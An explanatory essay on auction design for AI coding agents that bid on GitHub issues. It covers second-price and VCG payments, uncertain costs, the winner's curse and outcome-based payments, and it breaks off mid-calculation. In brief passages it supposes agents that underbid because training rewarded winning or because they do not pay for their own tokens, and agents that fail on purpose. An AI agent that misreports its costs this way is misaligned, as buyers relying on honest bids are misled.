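# Second-Price Auctions for AI Coding Agents That Estimate Their Own Costs

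## What a second-price auction guarantees when bidders know their costs

In a reverse second-price auction, bidders compete for a job by submitting sealed prices. The lowest bidder wins, and the buyer pays it the second-lowest price. William Vickrey proposed the rule for both contracts and sales in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). A bidder that knows its cost for the job gains nothing by bidding any other amount. The buyer can therefore treat each bid as the bidder's actual cost and give the job to the bidder with the lowest cost.

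Researchers have proposed using auctions to assign programming jobs to AI coding agents. Vickrey's argument depends on bidders knowing their costs, but a coding agent does not know beforehand what a job will cost it or whether it will succeed.

### Coding agents, issues and costs

A coding agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that lets the model read files, run tests and retry. Its work often starts from an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request on GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code. The agent changes the code and submits the change for review. *AIDev* (2026) gives an example in which the agent GitHub Copilot opened a pull request (a proposal to merge a change), a human reviewer commented on it, and Copilot dealt with the comment in a follow-up commit.

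An attempt costs money whether or not it works. Providers charge for every token a language model reads or writes. A token is a unit of text about the length of a short word. At illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, an agent that reads 1.5 million tokens and writes 100,000 while working on an issue costs $6. The same model can cost more in one scaffold than in another, because the scaffold determines how many files the model reads and how often it retries.

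Researchers commonly measure these agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) explains that a system receives the issue description and source code and has to produce a patch. The patch counts as correct if the repository's tests pass. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that the benchmark sped up the development of coding agents by showing how hard the task was for language models. An auction also needs a way to judge the finished work without relying on the bidder's word, and the benchmark provides one.

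In *GHIssueMarket*, Fouad and Maia (2024) proposed a sandbox, a controlled virtual environment in which coding agents would outsource GitHub issues to one another through reverse auctions, to study whether agents could earn enough to cover their own costs. The paper sets out four hypotheses for planned experiments but reports no auction results. Its only data are the costs of running two agents on SWE-bench. It does not specify how much a winning agent would receive, and the analysis below depends on that detail.

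The first author later simulated auctions for a master's dissertation, *Software Engineering Agent Economics* (Ibrahim, 2025). The simulations used synthetic tasks in the style of LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, instead of the real issues envisaged in the original proposal. The winner of each auction received the amount it bid, a rule known as pay-as-bid, so the results provide no evidence about the second-price rule. Each of the three experiments also compared only one pair of runs, so the results demonstrate the software more than they show how such markets behave.

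### Three agents and one issue

Suppose three agents could each fix an issue for certain, at costs of $6, $9 and $14, and each knows its own cost. Each bids that cost. The $6 agent wins, the buyer pays it $9, and it makes a $3 profit. The other two do no work and receive nothing. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, gives the same payment rule for buying from the lowest-cost seller. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2002), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, note that a second-price auction solves the problem of assigning one task when no agent can fail.

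The proof relies on the fact that the winner's payment does not depend on its own bid. Suppose an agent has cost *c* and the lowest bid among its rivals is *r*. If the agent bids below *r*, it wins, receives *r* and makes *r* − *c*. If it bids above *r*, it loses and makes nothing. Its bid therefore affects only whether it wins. The agent does better by winning when *r* is above *c* and by losing when *r* is below *c*. Bidding exactly *c* gives it the better result in both cases, even if it doesn't know *r*. When *r* equals *c*, it makes zero either way.

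The table gives the $6 agent's profit for three bids it might make, against three possible values of the lowest rival bid.

| The $6 agent bids | Lowest rival bid $4 | Lowest rival bid $9 | Lowest rival bid $14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | −$2 | $3 | $8 |
| $6 | $0 | $3 | $8 |
| $10 | $0 | $0 | $8 |

An agent whose cost is $6 never earns more by bidding $10 instead of $6. If the lowest rival bid is $14, the agent wins and receives $14 with either bid. If the lowest rival bid is $9, an agent that bids $10 loses a job that would have earned it $3. It loses a profitable job in the same way whenever the lowest rival bid falls between $6 and $10.

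A bid of $3 instead risks winning the job at a loss. If the lowest rival bid is $9, the agent wins, receives $9 and makes the same $3 profit as before. If the lowest rival bid is $4, the agent wins but receives only $4 for work that costs $6. Underbidding changes the result only when the lowest rival bid is between $3 and $6, and the agent always loses money in that range.

A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the others do. A mechanism is truthful, or incentive-compatible, if reporting your private information as you believe it to be is a best strategy. In a second-price auction, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. The $6 agent doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids, because $6 is its best bid however well or badly they bid.

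Pay-as-bid lacks this property. A winner that is paid its own bid makes no profit if it bids its cost, so it has to bid more, and how much more depends on what it expects the others to bid. In a single auction the rule encourages bids above true cost, since a winner that bid below its cost would be sure to lose money, although Ibrahim writes that the rule can encourage bids below true cost. Vickrey worked out the equilibrium for a simple case, and his result also applies to contracts. Suppose every agent knows that each cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $20, and that the buyer will pay at most $20. With three bidders, each bids its cost plus a third of the difference between that cost and $20. The $6 agent bids $10.67, the $9 agent $12.67 and the $14 agent $16.

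The cheapest agent still wins in this example, and the buyer pays $10.67 instead of the $9 it would pay under the second-price rule. But Vickrey showed that in the symmetric case the two rules lead to the same average price, which here is $10. The stronger reason to prefer the second-price rule is that the pay-as-bid result depends on every bidder having the same correct beliefs about its rivals and calculating its bid correctly. When bidders differ in ways their rivals know about, the job can go to an agent that isn't the cheapest. For example, an agent known to be cheap might expect little competition and ask $11 for a job that costs it $8, then lose to a rival that expects more competition and asks $10 for a job that costs it $9.

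One of Ibrahim's experiments gives a small illustration of bids responding to rivals. In one run, the bidding agents' prompt included an instruction to take the current best bid into account. In the other, they had the same information but no such instruction. With the instruction, fewer auctions ended in a sale, and prices were lower in those that did. Each condition was run only once, so chance could explain either difference.

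Vickrey counted the saved effort as a separate advantage of his second-price rule, since bidders don't have to study the whole market as they would under pay-as-bid. They only need to estimate their own cost of doing the job, though this is the hard part for a coding agent.

The guarantee covers only a bidder acting alone. Vickrey assumed that bidders do not collude, but collusion is easy when one company can run many software agents. If the same company owns the $6 agent and the $9 agent, it can withhold the $9 bid, and the buyer pays $14 instead of $9 for the same work. The buyer can also cheat by inventing a rival bid of $6.01 after opening the bids, so that it pays $6.01 instead of $9. Vickrey's remedy was to have a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids before the buyer sees them, and to let the winner see the bid that set its price.

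A buyer can honestly limit what it pays by setting a reserve price, the most it will pay, as long as it does so independently of the bids. The reserve works like another rival bid for the agents. With a reserve of $8, the $6 agent wins and receives $8. With a reserve of $5, the issue stays open, even though an agent could have fixed it for $6 and the buyer might have been happy to pay that. Bidding its cost is still an agent's dominant strategy in both cases, because its bid doesn't affect how much it is paid if it wins.

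### Several issues at once

Issues come in groups, and the costs of fixing them interact. An agent that has already read a repository to fix one bug may be able to fix a second more cheaply. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price rule to this case. Each agent reports a cost for every set of issues it might take on. The mechanism chooses the assignment with the lowest total reported cost and pays each agent *i* the amount

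*T*ᵢ = *C*₋ᵢ − *O*ᵢ

Here *C*₋ᵢ is the lowest total cost at which the other agents could do all the issues without *i*, and *O*ᵢ is the cost they report for the issues they do under the chosen assignment. The difference is how much *i*'s presence reduces the other agents' total cost. With a single issue, *C*₋ᵢ for the winner is the second-lowest bid and *O*ᵢ is zero, so the formula reduces to the second-price rule.

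Take two agents and two issues, with these costs in dollars:

| | Issue 1 alone | Issue 2 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Agent B | 5 | 5 | 10 |

There are four ways to assign the two issues: A does both for $8, A does the first and B the second for $9, B does both for $10, or B does the first and A the second for $11. The mechanism assigns both to A. Without A, B would have done both for $10, and under the chosen assignment B does nothing, so A receives 10 − 0 = $10 and gains $2. B receives 8 − 8 = $0, because A does both for $8 whether or not B takes part.

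Suppose A tried to get more by reporting a cost of $9.50 for the pair. Splitting the issues at a total of $9 would then look cheapest, so A would get only the first issue and B would do the second for $5. A would receive $10 − $5 = $5 for work costing $4, and its gain would fall from $2 to $1. A smaller exaggeration, such as reporting $8.50, would change neither the assignment nor the payment.

The general proof follows the same steps. An agent's profit is its payment minus its true cost, which equals *C*₋ᵢ minus the sum of *O*ᵢ and that true cost. The agent cannot change *C*₋ᵢ, which depends only on the others' reports, so it maximises its profit by making the sum as small as possible. The mechanism minimises exactly that sum if the agent reports truthfully, and a false report can only lead it to minimise the wrong total. The agent's interest therefore coincides with the group's, which Nisan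 identifies as the main idea of the construction.

Two separate second-price auctions would do worse. If each agent bid its stand-alone costs, A would win the first issue and receive $5, and B would win the second and receive $6. The work would cost $9 instead of $8, and the buyer would pay $11 instead of the $10 it pays under VCG. It is also unclear what an honest bid from A on the second issue would be. That issue costs A $6 alone but only $4 more if it also wins the first, and A must submit its sealed bid before the first issue is awarded.

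Under VCG, an agent facing ten issues would have to forecast and report its costs for 1,023 different sets of issues. Some other agent must also be able to take over whatever *i* does, or *C*₋ᵢ is undefined. Nisan makes the corresponding assumption when applying the formula to a communication network, where there must be a route that avoids any given link. The payments can also be large. Vickrey analysed a similar scheme for a public marketing agency and doubted that anyone could justify its expense.

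### What the proofs take for granted

Both proofs rely on five assumptions about the bidder.

- It knows its cost. The single-issue argument compares *r* with a definite number *c*. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2015), in *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, show that truthful bidding can stop being dominant when a bidder knows only a set of values its own valuation might take.

- It pays its cost. Bidding $3 for a $6 job is a mistake only for someone who has to cover the difference. If a developer pays the token bill while the agent's instructions reward it for winning jobs, the threat of a loss does nothing to discipline the bid.

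- It finishes the work. The $9 in the example buys a fix, and every agent delivers one. Porter and colleagues show that standard solutions break down once agents may fail and only they know how likely that is.

- It wants only profit. Nisan's model adds money and the value of the outcome together and supposes that each participant maximises the total. An agent that also put a value of $2 on winning, perhaps because its training had rewarded finished tasks, would do best to bid $4 on a $6 job. It would be bidding truthfully by its own lights, and the buyer could no longer read its cost from its bid.

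- It learns nothing about its own cost from rivals' bids. Nisan calls this the private-values assumption. It is doubtful for coding agents built on similar models. If the $6 agent could see that two near-copies of itself had bid $9 and $14, it would have some reason to think it had missed a difficulty in the issue.

Coding agents violate some of these assumptions more than others. A platform can largely ensure that losses matter by requiring each agent's owner to pay for its tokens. But whatever the payment rule, an agent that hasn't opened the files can't know how long a bug will take to find.

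### Honest bids and accurate bids

A report is honest if it matches the agent's own belief about its cost, and accurate if it matches the actual cost of doing the work. For an AI agent, "belief" can simply mean the estimate it makes from the information it has, before any adjustment for what would be profitable to report. When a bidder knows its cost, an honest report is also accurate, so the usual statement of the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two. The payment rule secures only honesty, and the assignment is efficient because bidders also know their costs.

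Suppose the first of the three agents expects the job to cost $6 and bids $6, but the job actually costs it $12. It wins, receives $9 and loses $3. The work has cost $12 when the second agent would have done it for $9. Nobody misreported anything, and the first agent's bid was the best available given what it believed. A dishonest bid can also turn out to be accurate, as when an agent expects a cost of $6, bids $9 and then spends $9.

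The complaint that nobody can verify an agent's bid covers two problems. The agent cannot check its cost forecast before it tries the task, because it finds out only during the attempt how many files it must read and how many test runs will fail. The buyer, meanwhile, cannot see what the agent believes. Vickrey's second-price rule addresses only the second problem. It removes the agent's reason to misreport its forecast, so the buyer does not need to see it.

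Whether the buyer can check the finished work depends on the issue. If a test suite covers the bug, the buyer can run it, though a pass shows only that the patch satisfies those tests. If the issue asks for a clearer settings page, somebody has to judge the result. Ibrahim lists test suites, static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and human approval as possible criteria for settling a job, and some of these are much more open to dispute than others.

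After the work is done, token logs show what the winner spent, provided the buyer can trust whoever keeps them, and tests show whether the patch passes. But a $12 bill after a $6 bid could reflect a poor forecast, a sound forecast and bad luck, or a deliberate underbid by an agent that was not paying for its own tokens. Telling these apart takes many bids with known outcomes. The losing agents also never attempt the issue, so the buyer does not learn whether an agent that bid $9 would have done the job for $9.

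## A bidder that can only estimate its cost

A coding agent can't know in advance what an issue will cost, but it can base its bid on an estimate. Suppose an agent reads an issue and estimates a 70% chance of a quick fix costing $4 and a 30% chance of a long search costing $14. Its expected cost is the probability-weighted average: 0.7 × $4 + 0.3 × $14 = $7. Under a few conditions, $7 is its best bid whatever the other agents do.

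If an agent with unknown cost *C* and expected cost *μ* wins against a lowest rival bid of *r*, it receives *r* and makes *r* − *C*, which averages *r* − *μ*. The argument for known costs therefore still holds with *μ* in place of the known cost, so the agent's best bid is *μ*. With this bid, the agent in the example wins against a rival bid of $9, gaining $5 on 70% of such jobs and losing $5 on the rest, for an average profit of $2. A bid of $4, its most likely cost, would also win against a rival bid of $5, and the agent would then lose $2 on average. A bid of $14 would ensure that the agent never lost money, but it would no longer win the $9 job.

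*Valuation Uncertainty and Imperfect Introspection in Second-Price Auctions*, by Thompson and Leyton-Brown, proves the equivalent result for sales, where bidders are unsure what an item is worth to them. Each bidder must be risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average profit. The bidders' values must be independent, each bidder must be able to investigate only its own value, and all investigation must end before bidding starts. These conditions ensure that a bidder learns nothing new about its own value by winning. A coding agent must also pay its own costs, as in the known-cost case.

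Noise alone therefore gives an agent no reason to bid anything except its expected cost, even if its forecasts are often $5 out. But noise does affect who gets the work. Suppose agent A would do a job for exactly $9, while agent B would need either $4 or $16, with equal chance. B's expected cost is $10, so A wins and the work costs $9. If the buyer knew B's actual cost, it would give B the job whenever that cost was $4, and the average cost would fall to $6.50. For this reason, Thompson and Leyton-Brown call the auction efficient given the bidders' final beliefs, but not necessarily given their actual values.

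### Sandholm's limitations of the Vickrey auction

Sandholm (2000), in *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions*, reviewed the rule's weaknesses because many people had advocated it for multiagent systems, in which programs act for different owners. Some affect even bidders that know their costs. Bidders can collude, the auctioneer can lie, and other rules can give the auctioneer a better price. Truthful bids also reveal sensitive information. A buyer that sees a $6 bid and pays $9 knows that the agent made $3, and can use that the next time they negotiate.

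Sandholm also found that bidders have reason to lie when related jobs go to auction one after another. Suppose one agent could fix one issue for $4, a second for $6, or both for $8, and a rival could fix each for $5. If the first agent wins the first issue, the second will cost it only $4 more, so it will beat the rival's $5 bid and make $1. If it loses the first issue, it will make nothing on the second. Winning the first issue is therefore worth an extra $1, and the agent should bid $3 for work that costs it $4. It has to predict its rival's later bid to work out that discount.

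A risk-averse bidder that is unsure of its cost does not bid its expected cost. Suppose agent B's owner counts each dollar of loss twice. At a price of *b*, B has an even chance of gaining *b* − 4 or losing 16 − *b*. The owner is indifferent when *b* − 4 = 2(16 − *b*), which gives a price of $12. B's best bid is then $12 whatever its rivals do, so it still has a dominant strategy, but it bids $2 more than its expected cost. A rival that knows its own cost is $11 would win the job, even though such jobs cost B only $10 on average.

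A company that runs many jobs has less reason to be cautious. At a price of $11, a single job earns B $1 on average, but B either gains $7 or loses $5. Over 400 such jobs with independent costs, the company would make about $400 and would have less than one chance in a thousand of losing money. Running many jobs gives less protection if one model makes all the forecasts and misjudges many of the jobs in the same way.

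Risk can have a larger effect when bidders' values depend on each other's information. *Precautionary Bidding in Auctions* studies buyers who become less risk-averse as they get richer. When an item's value becomes riskier, these buyers cut their bids by more than the extra compensation they need for bearing the risk, because an extra dollar matters more to them when the outcome is riskier. Bidders for a contract would correspondingly ask for a higher price.

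### Paying to learn the cost

An agent can often improve its estimate before bidding, for example by reading the repository or reproducing the bug, but this uses tokens. Suppose B, again risk-neutral, can spend $1 to find out whether its cost is $4 or $16. It bids $10 if it doesn't inspect, and the cost it finds if it does.

| Lowest rival bid | B's average profit without inspecting | B's average profit if it inspects | Gain from inspecting |
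|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| $10 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| $13 | $3 | $3.50 | $0.50 |
| $20 | $10 | $9 | −$1 |

If the rival bids $10 and B doesn't inspect, they tie, and B makes nothing on average whether it wins or loses. If B inspects, half the time it finds a cost of $4, wins and makes $6. The rest of the time it bids $16 and loses the job. Its profit averages $3 before the inspection fee and $2 after. If the rival bids $20, B wins at either cost, so inspecting wastes $1.

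Inspecting can benefit B only when the lowest rival bid is between $6 and $14. B still has a best bid once it has decided what to learn, but it must guess its rivals' bids to decide whether to inspect. Vickrey designed the rule to spare bidders this kind of guessing, which Sandholm calls counterspeculation. *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty over One's Own Private Value in Auctions* (Rasmusen, 2006) uses the same reluctance to pay for an estimate that may turn out to be useless to explain last-minute bidding in online auctions. People bid late to avoid prompting rivals to work out how much they themselves value the item.

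When two agents face the same choice, each agent's decision depends on the other's. Suppose each agent's cost is equally likely to be $4 or $16, independent of the other's, and either agent can pay $1 to inspect. The table gives averages per job.

| | Cost of the work | Cost of inspecting | Buyer pays | Agents' profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither inspects | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 and $0 |
| One inspects | $7 | $1 | $13 | $2 for the inspector, $3 for the other |
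| Both inspect | $7 | $2 | $13 | $2 each |

If neither agent inspects, either could make $2 by inspecting. If both inspect, either could raise its profit from $2 to $3 by not inspecting. The best arrangement is for exactly one to inspect. This is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. But identical agents have no way to decide which of them should pay the $1.

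Thompson and Leyton-Brown analyse this game in its sale form. If the bidders cannot coordinate, each inspects with probability 1 − 4*c*, where *c* is the inspection cost as a fraction of the gap between the high and low values. Here *c* is 1/12, so each agent inspects two-thirds of the time. Sometimes both or neither inspect, and the average total cost of work and inspection rises from $8 to $8.67. The auctioneer could signal which agents should inspect, but with two agents this would leave the auctioneer slightly worse off. Thompson and Leyton-Brown attribute this to the small number of bidders.

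Adding bidders doesn't lead to much more inspection. Their formula implies that when four or more agents bid in this example and none of them randomizes over whether to inspect, exactly two inspect. A third inspector would profit only if its own cost turned out to be $4 and the other two inspectors' costs were both $16. This one-in-eight chance of making $6 is worth 75 cents on average, less than the $1 the inspection costs.

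*Miscomputing Ratio* (Larson and Sandholm, 2002) measures what bidders lose when each decides independently how much to compute its valuations. The baseline is a controller that decides how much each bidder computes but lets it choose its own bids. The miscomputing ratio is the bidders' highest total profit under the controller divided by their lowest total profit in any Nash equilibrium. In the two-agent example, the bidders would make $5 in total if a controller told one of them to inspect, and they make $4 in the worst equilibrium, so the ratio is 1.25.

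Larson and Sandholm prove that the ratio can be arbitrarily large. In their proof, all the agents compute until a deadline, and the two highest values are almost equal, so competition leaves the winner with almost no profit. A controller would let only the strongest bidder compute, and that bidder would get the item for nothing. The bidders' extra profit under a controller would come from the seller, so a large ratio need not mean that the auction wasted anything. In a fuller version of the paper, they include the auctioneer's gain in the total and find that deadlines are then enough to achieve the best outcome.

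They also report earlier work on what agents choose to compute. When computing is free up to a deadline, an agent has a dominant strategy of working only on its own valuation. When computing costs money, agents in some equilibria use part of their computing to estimate their rivals' valuations. This could be easy for a coding agent whose rival uses the same public model, because the agent could run that model itself.

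Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*, asked which auctions remove the need to guess about rivals. Their answer is the sequential posted-price auction, in which the auctioneer offers one bidder at a time a fixed price until one accepts. A bidder that knows the price can decide whether an inspection is worthwhile without considering its rivals.

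Suppose the buyer offers the first of the two agents $10 and, if it refuses, offers the second $15. The first agent inspects and accepts if its cost is $4. The second accepts without inspecting, because that earns it $5 on average, compared with $4.50 if it inspects. On average, the work and the inspection cost $8 in total, which matches the best arrangement in the auction, and the buyer pays $12.50. But the buyer has to know the possible costs and the inspection fee to choose these prices, and it doesn't need to know either to run the second-price auction.

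For bidders with independent private values, Thompson and Leyton-Brown prove that every sequential posted-price auction has dominant strategies. They also show that in some settings, every deterministic auction that has dominant strategies and charges losers nothing produces the same results as some sequential posted-price auction. Celis, Karlin and colleagues, in *Approximately Revenue-Maximizing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*, find that in many settings the only optimal mechanisms with dominant strategies are sequential posted-price auctions.

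### The winner's curse

Suppose five agents would each spend $10 on an issue. Each independently estimates its cost as $6, $10 or $14, with equal probability. The estimates are correct on average, and each agent bids its raw estimate.

The second-lowest bid is $6 if at least two agents estimate $6, which happens with probability 131/243. It is $14 if at least four agents estimate $14, which happens with probability 11/243. Otherwise it is $10. The price averages about $8.02, so the winner, which spends $10, loses about $1.98 on average. This loss, known as the winner's curse, occurs because the lowest bidder tends to be the agent that most underestimated the job's cost, and it grows as more agents bid.

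| Number of agents | Average price | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $11.78 | $1.78 |
| 3 | $10.00 | $0 |
| 5 | $8.02 | −$1.98 |
| 10 | $6.42 | −$3.58 |

The agents lose money here because they bid their raw estimates instead of their expected costs. If an agent had learned from past jobs that issues like this cost $10, and that its estimates scatter around that figure, it would treat a $6 estimate as noise and bid $10. If all five did this, the price would be $10 and the winner would break even. Real issues vary in cost, so an estimate carries some information, and an agent should usually adjust it only partway toward the average. An estimate of $6 might imply an expected cost of $8.

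An agent needs to correct further when its rivals' estimates contain information about its own cost. Suppose an issue is equally likely to be easy, costing any agent $6, or hard, costing any agent $14. Each of five agents independently judges which it is and is right 75% of the time. Given only its own verdict, an agent expects a cost of $8 if it judged the issue easy and $12 if hard. If all five bid their expected costs, the winner loses about 70 cents on average, even though each agent correctly calculated its expected cost from what it knew.

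The $12 bids cause most of the loss. An agent that bids $12 can win only if the other four also judged the issue hard, and when all five judge it hard, the expected cost is $13.97. If the agents bid $13.97 when they judge an issue hard, the winner's average loss falls to about 7 cents. Raising their bids by about 10 cents when they judge an issue easy removes the rest.

Brinkman, Wellman and Page (2014), in *Signal Structure and Strategic Information Acquisition*, apply this reasoning to second-price sales with two bidders. When both have observed a signal about an item worth the same to each, a bidder in equilibrium bids what the item would be worth if its rival had seen the same signal. Competing bidders may also uncover less information than they could. Suppose the item has two attributes and is worth 1 if both are good and 0 otherwise, and each bidder can check one attribute with 60%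 accuracy. Each bidder earns 0.023 on average when both check the same attribute and 0.020 when they check different ones. They therefore check the same attribute, although checking different ones would reveal more.

People often fail to make these corrections. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) reports experiments in which subjects bidding for an item of unknown common value tended to bid more than its expected value given their own signal, when even bidding that expected value would have been too much. When the shared unknown was a probability, they tended to bid below the equilibrium level, and winners were less exposed to the winner's curse. A GitHub issue has both an unknown cost and an unknown chance of success, so it isn't obvious which pattern human bidders would follow.

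Agents built on the same base model are likely to share some of their errors. If the five agents with $6, $10 and $14 estimates always made the same error, they would all submit the same bid. The price would average $10, and the winner would break even over many jobs, losing $4 on a third of them and gaining $4 on another third. Shared errors thus weaken the winner's curse, because no agent's estimate is lower than the others'. They don't help if the model underestimates costs on average, since every bid would then be too low.

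They also make agreement between agents less informative. If all five verdicts of "hard" come from near-copies of one model, the other four add little information to the first, and the expected cost stays close to $12. An agent that raised its bid to $13.97 would overcorrect. To choose the right correction, it would have to know how closely its rivals' errors match its own, which a sealed-bid auction does not by itself reveal.

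### Bidders that know only a range

An agent can calculate an expected cost only if it can assign probabilities to the possible costs. Chiesa and colleagues study bidders that cannot do this. In their example, a bidder consults several experts, gets a different probability distribution from each, and believes only that one of the distributions is right. A coding agent would be in a similar position if it prompted a model for a forecast in three different ways and got three different answers.

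Suppose an agent knows only that its cost is between $6 and $10, and the lowest rival bid is $8. Bidding $6 is better than bidding $9 if the cost turns out to be $6, and worse if it turns out to be $10. Without probabilities, the agent cannot weigh one case against the other, so it has no dominant bid. It can still rule out bids outside the range. A bid of $5 never does better than a bid of $6, and it loses money if the lowest rival bid is $5.50. An agent that judged every bid by its worst possible outcome would again have a dominant strategy of bidding $10.

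Chiesa and colleagues prove that asking agents to report their whole range of possible costs doesn't restore truthfulness. Consider the ranges $6–$10 and $8–$12, which both include $8 and $9. If an honest report is always best, an agent must do equally well with either report, whether its cost is $8 or $9. That is possible only if the two reports bring the same chance of winning and the same expected payment. The same argument applies to $8–$12 and $10–$14, and so on along the scale, so an agent's report cannot affect its chance of winning or its expected payment. When the possible ranges overlap like this, an auction with dominant strategies can guarantee little more than choosing a winner at random.

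Vickrey's rule does better if the agents just bid within their ranges. If no range is wider than *δ*, the winner's cost is at most *δ* above its bid, and the cheapest agent's cost is at most *δ* below its own bid. The winner bid no more than the cheapest agent did, so the work costs at most 2*δ* more than necessary. For example, an optimistic agent with a range of $8–$12 might bid $8 and tie with a pessimistic agent whose range is $4–$8. If the optimist wins the tie and spends $12 on work the other agent would have done for $4, the loss is $8, twice the width of each range.

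For sales of *m* identical items, Chiesa and colleagues prove a corresponding limit of 2*mδ* on the loss under Vickrey's rule. They also show that any auction offering each of *n* bidders a finite number of strategies has a worst-case loss of at least about 2*mδ*(1 − 1/*n*). With five bidders, that is about 80% of the limit for Vickrey's rule. In the abstract of the published version, they call the rule's worst-case performance "not only very good, but also essentially optimal".

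The second-price rule's guarantee depends on how wide the ranges are. *Knightian Auctions* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2018) considers a single item whose value each bidder knows to within a proportion *δ* either way. The second-price rule guarantees about ((1 − *δ*)/(1 + *δ*))² of the highest possible value. That is 67% when *δ* is 0.1 but only 11% when *δ* is 0.5, and no auction without randomness can guarantee appreciably more. With two bidders, a randomised auction designed for a *δ* of 0.5 guarantees 56%, though choosing the winner by coin toss already guarantees 50%.

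Wide ranges can be just as damaging when the auction is for work. An agent with a range of $4–$16 might bid the bottom of its range and tie with an agent that has a range of $1–$4 and bids the top. If the first agent wins and spends $16 on a job that the second would have done for $1, the work costs 16 times as much as it needed to. Most auctions would turn out better, because this result requires an unlucky combination of bids and true costs. The worst-case limits hold only if each agent's range contains its true cost, so they do not cover an agent that estimates $6–$8 for an issue and then spends $20 on it.

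## A bidder that may fail: paying by outcome

A coding agent's attempt costs money and may still leave the issue unfixed, so a buyer that ranks agents by cost alone can choose badly. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2009) compares a data centre that costs £10 and always finishes the job with one that costs £5 and finishes one job in ten. The £10 centre might well be the better choice.

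Suppose a fix is worth *V* to the buyer, and an agent succeeds with probability *p* at a cost of *c* per attempt. Hiring the agent creates an expected surplus of *pV* − *c*, which the buyer and the agent share. The buyer should hire the agent with the highest surplus, or nobody if every surplus is negative. This requires honest reports of both *c* and *p*, but the VCG mechanism gives agents no reason to report *p* honestly.

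### Why every agent would claim certainty

In an example from Ramchurn and colleagues, three contractors compete for a job worth $300. Their costs are $100, $150 and $200, and their success probabilities are 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The expected surpluses are therefore $50, $120 and $100, so the second contractor should get the work.

Suppose the buyer applied VCG and used the reported probabilities to calculate the job's expected value. If everyone reported honestly, the second contractor would receive 0.9 × $300 − $100 = $170 and make a $20 profit. But the first contractor could claim that it always succeeds. Its apparent surplus would rise from $50 to $200, so it would win and receive $300 − $120 = $180 for an attempt that costs it $100, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

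VCG normally works because a winner's payment depends only on what the others report. Here the payment also includes the winner's own claimed probability multiplied by $300, so each percentage point it adds to the claim earns it another $3. Every contractor would claim to be certain of success, and the buyer would again be ranking them by cost alone. The first contractor would win and receive $150, the second-lowest cost. Since it finishes only half its jobs, the buyer would get $150 of value on average and gain nothing, compared with a gain of $100 under honest reports.

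### Paying after the attempt

Porter and colleagues solve this problem by making the payment depend on whether the work succeeds. Each agent reports its cost and its success probability, and the agent with the highest reported surplus wins. Let *W* be the highest reported surplus among the other agents, or zero if none is positive. The winner receives *V* − *W* if it succeeds and pays *W* if it fails. The losers receive nothing.

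A winner whose true cost is *c* and true success probability is *p* expects to make

*p*(*V* − *W*) − (1 − *p*)*W* − *c* = (*pV* − *c*) − *W*

The winner's own report does not appear in this expression, so, as in a second-price auction, it affects only whether the agent wins. The agent gains from winning when its true surplus is above *W* and loses when it is below, and an honest report makes it win in exactly the cases where it gains. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy. If the first contractor in the earlier example claimed certainty under this rule, it would receive $180 half the time and pay $120 otherwise, an average payment of $30. The attempt costs $100, so the contractor would lose $70 on average.

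Porter and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with three agents and a task worth $210.

| | Cost of an attempt | Success probability | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $30 | 0.5 | $75 |
| Agent 2 | $100 | 1 | $110 |
| Agent 3 | $60 | 0.9 | $129 |

Agent 3 wins, and *W* is agent 2's surplus of $110. Agent 3 receives $100 if it succeeds and pays $110 if it fails. After its $60 cost, it has a 90% chance of making $40 and a 10% chance of losing $170, so it expects to make $19, which is its surplus minus agent 2's.

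The buyer ends up with $110 either way. If agent 3 succeeds, the buyer pays $100 for a fix worth $210, and if it fails, the buyer collects the $110 fine. Agent 3 effectively buys the job for $110 and keeps its full value, which also gives it good reason to work. Porter and colleagues note that their results still hold if agents can fail on purpose. If agent 3 skipped this job, it would save $60 but pay $110 for certain. If it discovered halfway through that a sure fix would cost another $150, it would carry on, because success improves its payment by $210. It would stop if the fix would cost another $250, which is efficient because the fix is worth only $210 to the buyer.

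The buyer can rely on the surplus an agent reports but not on the probability of success it reports. For example, Agent 3 could report a cost of $81 and certain success, and its surplus would still be $129. Its chance of winning and its payments would also be the same, so it has no reason to prefer reporting its true cost and probability.

The guarantee also requires risk-neutral agents. If agent 3's owner counted each dollar of loss three times, winning would be worth 0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × 3 × $170 = −$15 to the owner, who would rather lose the auction. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015) prove in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* that, for a much wider class of tasks, this kind of payment cannot in general ensure honest reports unless participants are risk-neutral about failure.

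The mechanism also needs a test of success that the buyer does not control. Otherwise, a buyer could keep agent 3's working patch, declare it a failure, and collect $110 instead of paying $100, a gain of $210. Buyers who underpay are a concern in Diagon, where the buyer judges the work and sets the payment.

### A sincere mistake

The proof assumes that an agent knows its success probability. Suppose agent 1 sincerely believes that it will succeed for certain, when its true chance is 0.5. It reports a cost of $30 and a probability of 1, which gives it an apparent surplus of $180, and it beats agent 3. *W* is now agent 3's $129, so agent 1 receives $81 if it succeeds and pays $129 if it fails. It expects to make $81 − $30 = $51. In truth it expects to make

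0.5 × $81 − 0.5 × $129 − $30 = −$54

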